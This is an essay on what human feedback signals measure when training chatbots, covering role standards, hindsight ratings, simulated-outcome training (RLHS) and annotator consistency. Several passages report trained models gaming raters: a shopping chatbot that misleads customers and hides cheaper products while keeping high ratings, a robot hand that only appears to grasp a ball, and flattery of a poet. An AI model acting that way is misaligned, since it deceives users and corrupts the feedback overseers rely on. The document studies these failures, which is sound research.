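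The main objection to this target is that someone has to set the standards. A company could define a good assistant as whatever keeps customers, or impose criticism on people who write for fun. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, and they warn against just counting votes. For example, if most annotators don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a majority vote will allow it.

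| Target | What the developer should measure | What it favours for the poet |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Reported liking during the chat, and mood over months | Praise, unless criticism brings more pleasure later |
| Satisfied desire | What she consciously wants | Depends on whether wanting praise or wanting to write well counts for more |
| Choices endorsed on reflection | What she approves of when informed and unhurried | Criticism, unless her values change |
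| Standards for the role | Considered judgement of the answer by agreed standards | An honest opinion when she asks for one |

For a general-purpose assistant, role standards seem the most workable main target, because annotators can apply them to a single answer without knowing how the user's life will go. The developer could still use pleasure to choose between answers that meet the standards. Suppose the poet's enjoyment would be 90 out of 100 for flattery, 65 for tactful criticism and 40 for blunt criticism. If only the two critical answers are honest enough, the developer would train the assistant to give the tactful one. If the developer instead added pleasure and quality together, flattery could score highest despite being dishonest, because the poet would enjoy it so much.

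### What neuroscience can and can't settle

The discovery that "wanting" and "liking" depend on different brain systems may seem to show that developers should train on "liking". The argument would run as follows:

1. "Wanting" and "liking" are separate processes.
2. The poet returns because she "wants" the praise, and she hardly "likes" it any more.
3. Therefore the chatbot isn't benefiting her.

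The conclusion requires the further premise that "wanting" something benefits a person only if she also "likes" it. No brain scan could establish that premise, because two developers could agree on everything about her dopamine and still disagree about whether a compulsive but productive writing habit is good for her. Kahneman and colleagues also left such value judgements out of their analysis.

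The neuroscience is still useful once the developer has chosen a target. For example, it gives a hedonist a reason not to treat the poet's return visits as proof that she enjoys the chatbot.

### Asking separate questions

The simplest way to separate the constructs is to ask about each one. A developer could ask the poet how much she is enjoying the chat, how much she wants to continue, and whether she would like the chatbot to treat her this way in future. Her answers would reflect reported liking, conscious desire and endorsement, respectively, but none would measure "wanting" directly.

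The best evidence that such questions give different results comes from a study of news articles, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various articles, and trained a model to predict each rating. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 other people, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even those who had chosen not to. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. Answers are on a seven-point scale, except in the first row.

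| Outcome | Chosen by actual preference | Chosen by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The articles that attracted more people were also more enjoyable, but both desire and pleasure conflicted with people's judgement of what was good for them, as they do for the poet. A developer who replaced clicks with enjoyment ratings would still have recommended the articles that left people feeling less well off.

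But people gave these answers right after reading one article, and nobody checked whether the article had done them any good. The ideal-preference model ranked topics such as personal finance tips above a paternity scandal, and readers may assume that an article about saving money is good for them even if they learn nothing from it.

Other studies also suggest that the answer to one question can't replace the answer to another. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who used a chatbot repeatedly. At the first session, those with a personalised version were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to take its advice, but personalisation made no clear difference to how quickly people came to find the chatbot useful. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) measured momentary wellbeing, which is closer to what hedonists care about. Wellbeing was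 higher after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, but the researchers left open whether the benefit lasts.

A developer can also ask users for predicted utility. According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), film recommendation site members' guesses about how they would rate a particular film predicted their later ratings better than all the recommender's signals combined. Adding the guesses to those signals reduced the prediction error by a quarter. The question has to be about the item itself, since summaries of someone's earlier guesses worked less well. A chatbot user can't rate an answer she hasn't seen, but she could predict how much she would enjoy another evening of chatting.

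Extra questions take up users' time, and most of the film site's requests went unanswered. People who answer several questions at once may also let one overall impression influence every answer. A developer could instead ask each user one question chosen at random. This would still give the average for each construct, but it wouldn't show whether the people who enjoy flattery are the ones who disapprove of it.

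### Waiting before asking

A rating given days or weeks later can reflect what happened after the chat, but it is a worse measure of how the chat felt at the time.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, that asks for both kinds of rating. After a chat about something like travel or shopping, the user rates the conversation on six qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness. The extension then watches for a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email, and asks whether she would now rate the chat differently. Eight people used it for two weeks, and 71 of the 182 chats it recorded led to a second rating. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants said they revised their ratings because they had checked other sources or looked at their options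 again, not just because time had passed.

This is only a proof of concept. The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045. If the researchers tested all six qualities separately, they would have had roughly a one in four chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck. Users also had to let software monitor their browsing and email, although the extension kept the browsing history on their own computers unless they agreed to share it. Users gave a second rating only if the extension detected a later event, so they would mostly not have re-rated advice they ignored.

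Waiting to collect feedback matters most when good advice is unpleasant to hear. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that challenged people's beliefs about a breakup. Some found its directness uncomfortable, though others valued it. A single session reduced distress after seven days compared with no session, and a smaller difference seemed to remain after a month. The trial doesn't show that the people who felt uncomfortable benefited. But a developer who trained only on comfort during the session might have made the chatbot less direct without learning whether its directness helped.

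### Feedback after simulated consequences

Waiting weeks for every rating would slow training, and developers can't ethically give people bad advice just to see what happens. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulate the consequences before asking for feedback, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

They argue that someone who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how things will turn out, so the rating depends on predicted utility. The chatbot can influence that prediction, so training rewards it for making people too optimistic. Simulation removes this incentive if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. Even an inaccurate simulation can help, because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by lying.

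The main experiments concerned shopping. A customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. Only the chatbot knows the products' features. Liang and colleagues scored each decision as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product has the feature.

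A customer who pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77. Liang and colleagues call this score true utility, but it measures whether the customer met a goal at a good price, not how she felt.

The researchers trained one chatbot on feedback given straight after the conversation and another on feedback given after a simulated purchase, once the customer knew whether the product met their requirement. They then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether they had got what they needed. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and these choices gave the regret rate.

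| Outcome | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, but the one that left most customers with regrets scored slightly higher. A developer relying on these ratings would have had a slight reason to prefer the worse chatbot. Its immediate ratings were also uncorrelated with true utility, although the other chatbot's were correlated. So training can change how closely ratings correlate with true utility, as well as which answers people see.

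Training a smaller model had even larger effects. On a scale from −1 to 1, training on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71. Training on simulated outcomes lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small model, rather than a much larger one, simulated the outcomes, which supports the claim that simulations needn't be very accurate.

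These results depend heavily on simulation. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and gave all the feedback used in training. Liang and colleagues checked it against people in ten scenarios, and its preferred shop matched the majority choice every time. But a true agreement rate of 74% would still produce ten matches out of ten about 5% of the time. The main study used real participants, but they shopped for imaginary products they would never have to live with, and half of them finished within five minutes.

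Partial hindsight also misses some failures. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, because she never heard about the cheaper one. Customers who bought nothing also learned nothing more, so a chatbot could talk someone out of a good purchase without lowering its later rating. Liang and colleagues also tried giving the simulated customer full information about the products, but real customers rarely have that.

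For the poet, the developer would have to simulate what months of praise or criticism do to her writing, which is much harder than checking a product's features. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping a simulation after N steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the difference between two policies can be wrong by at most

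γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10 in total. Stopping the simulation at once (N = 0) could make the comparison wrong by up to 9, stopping after 20 steps by up to 1.1, and after 50 by up to 0.05. Looking further ahead therefore makes the comparison more reliable only if the simulation gets the later steps right, and nobody has a reliable simulation of a poet's development.

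### Whether hindsight is a better judge

Hindsight is also biased. People tend to judge a decision by its outcome, even when the outcome was luck, and to overestimate afterwards how predictable it was. They may also remember a long experience mainly by its best moment and its end. If the poet wins a small prize after months of flattery, she may conclude that the flattery helped.

One reply is that luck averages out over many ratings. Suppose a chatbot can recommend either a train that is on time 95% of the time or one that is on time 80% of the time, and people give five stars if they arrive on time and one star if they don't. Some people will unfairly blame the better recommendation, but it will still average 4.8 stars, compared with 4.2 for the other.

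Averaging doesn't work as well for rare disasters. Suppose a chatbot advises travellers to skip insurance, and 1% of those who do face a ruinous bill. If they give the advice one star and everyone else gives it five, it averages 4.96. Travellers advised to buy insurance they turned out not to need might give only four. The scale can't reflect how much worse a ruinous bill is than a wasted premium, so a chatbot trained on these ratings would learn to advise against insurance. Asking people whether the advice was sensible given what the chatbot knew would help, although knowing the outcome may influence that answer too.

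Another reply is that hindsight ratings only have to be better than immediate ones. An immediate rating depends on the user's forecast, which the chatbot can distort, whereas the outcome may expose a false claim. This reply is convincing for televisions and trains but much less so for flattery, because the poet may never get clear evidence about her poems, and the praise may have changed the standards by which she later judges them.

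*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes correcting directly for raters' mistaken beliefs. In one well-known case, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If a developer knew that the raters believed the robot had grasped the ball, the rewards would be good evidence that the raters valued grasping.

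Suppose the poet's ratings depend on honesty and praise, and she believes everything the chatbot says about her poems. She gives four points to an answer that seems honest and full of praise, and three to one that seems honest but contains no praise. If the values of the two features add up, she values honesty at 3 and praise at 1. The first answer was actually dishonest, so by her own values it is worth only 1, while the second, which was honest, is worth 3. The developer can separate the two values because the answers seemed different to her. If every answer had seemed equally honest and full of praise, the developer could learn only that the two features are worth 4 together. The method is still theoretical, and the developer would have to find out both what she believed and what was true.

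### Checking whether answers are stable

None of these questions help much if people answer them arbitrarily. Ghafouri and colleagues propose several checks, each of which can detect a different problem:

| Check | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question on another day | Answers with no opinion behind them |
| Ask an equivalent question in different words | Preferences that depend on wording |
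| Change the order of the answers | Choices made with little effort, such as always picking the first |
| Ask several questions about the same quality | Different interpretations of a term such as "helpful" |

These checks measure the quality of the answers but don't isolate a construct. The poet could say every week that she enjoys the chatbot and disapproves of it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that testing every item would be expensive, but think that repeating a small share may be enough. If a developer repeated 500 of 10,000 comparisons and people chose the same answer 80% of the time, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to judge the whole dataset, but not any one annotator.

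Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or give less weight to answers with no opinion behind them, and rewrite questions whose answers depend on the wording. They don't recommend discarding all unstable answers, since these can still carry information. They say nobody yet knows whether filtering annotations this way produces better reward models.

### Training annotators to fit a model

Developers usually choose a formula for how people form preferences and hope that annotators fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the formula instead. Using the delivery van clips again, they tried to get participants to judge the driving either by total reward or by regret, which is how far it fell short of the best possible driving. The aim was to isolate one kind of considered judgement.

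The researchers tried three methods. Some participants saw each clip's total reward or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these and practised using it. A third group had no special training, but instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Showing people the numbers made their choices fit the intended model better, and so did training them. Changing the question had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for total reward. In a version of the task that involved chance, a question meant to encourage one model moved people significantly towards another. Except in the test that showed numbers on the screen, each group had only nine or ten people.

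Training also had drawbacks. When people learned to calculate regret in one task and then judged clips from a different one, their choices fitted the regret model no better than those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the calculations had tired the trained group. People trained to use total reward in the original task did so more consistently, but the reward function learned from their choices led to worse driving than the one learned from untrained people's choices.

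A critic could object that such training creates the preferences it records. If annotators learn to choose by a formula, their choices may show only that they learned it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people express what they value. This is believable in their experiment, because they had told everyone how many points each event was worth. But someone who compares two replies to the poet has no such list, and if she has no settled view about flattery, the training could give her one.

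Whether that is a problem depends on the annotator's role. Teaching her the developer's standard is appropriate if her job is to extend the developer's judgement, but it would make her answers unreliable evidence of what users enjoy or approve of. Developers could test for this by training two groups to use different models, then inferring each group's underlying values with the model it was taught. If training changes only how people express their values, the two sets of values should agree.

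A developer may also not want every annotator to judge by the same criterion. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing, but buying a ticket can still be a bad decision. Asking some annotators to judge outcomes and others to judge decisions would capture both.

### Measuring everything on the same conversations

Most of these studies measured one or two constructs, so they can't show how much each contributes to a thumbs-up or a return visit. A single study could measure all of the constructs.

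The study might recruit 800 adults who want feedback on their own writing and randomly give each of them one of two chatbots for six weeks. Both would be warm, but one would praise everything and the other would give an honest opinion. With about 400 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Participants could use their chatbot as much as they liked and would not be paid for using it. As in Kirk and colleagues' trial, they would fill in wellbeing questionnaires at the start and the end.

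| When | Measure | What it best reflects |
|---|---|---|
| At random times | Whether people open the chatbot just after its familiar sound or an unfamiliar one | "Wanting", tentatively |
| Before a chat | How pleasant they expect it to be | Predicted utility |
| During the chat | How pleasant it is now | Reported liking |
| Right after the chat | How much they want to continue | Conscious desire |
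| Once a week | Whether they choose another chat or a small payment | Decision utility |
| A week after the chat | How pleasant it was | Remembered utility |
| A week after the chat | Whether they want the chatbot to treat them this way | Endorsement on reflection |
| After the study | Experienced editors' ratings of the chatbot's comments | Considered judgement by the standards of the role |

The developer's usual signals would come from the same conversations. Participants could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down and would sometimes choose between two replies. The software would log how long they stayed and when they returned. Annotators who had never met the participants would compare the same pairs of replies.

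The researchers could then estimate how strongly each signal reflects pull, pleasure and judgement. Suppose that among chats the editors rate equally good, those that people enjoy 10 points more get 8 more thumbs-ups per 100. Among chats that people enjoy equally, those the editors rate 10 points higher get only 2 more. The thumbs-ups would then mostly reflect enjoyment. The researchers would need to repeat some questions to estimate how noisy each measure is, because a noisy measure would seem to matter less than it does.

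Asking so many questions could change how people behave. Someone who has to say every week whether she approves of flattery may start to avoid it. To check for this, another 400 people, half with each chatbot, could answer no questions until the end. If they returned about as often as the people who were questioned throughout, and used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in much the same way, the questions probably didn't change behavior much.

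The study would also show how common the poet's situation is, by counting the people who enjoy the praise, come back for it and still disapprove of it a week later. Developers could save money by asking about endorsement only right after a chat, if those answers almost perfectly predicted the answers a week later. But the early answers might be that predictive only for the honest chatbot, just as immediate ratings tracked true utility for only one of Liang and colleagues' chatbots. In that case, developers would have to keep asking some users later.
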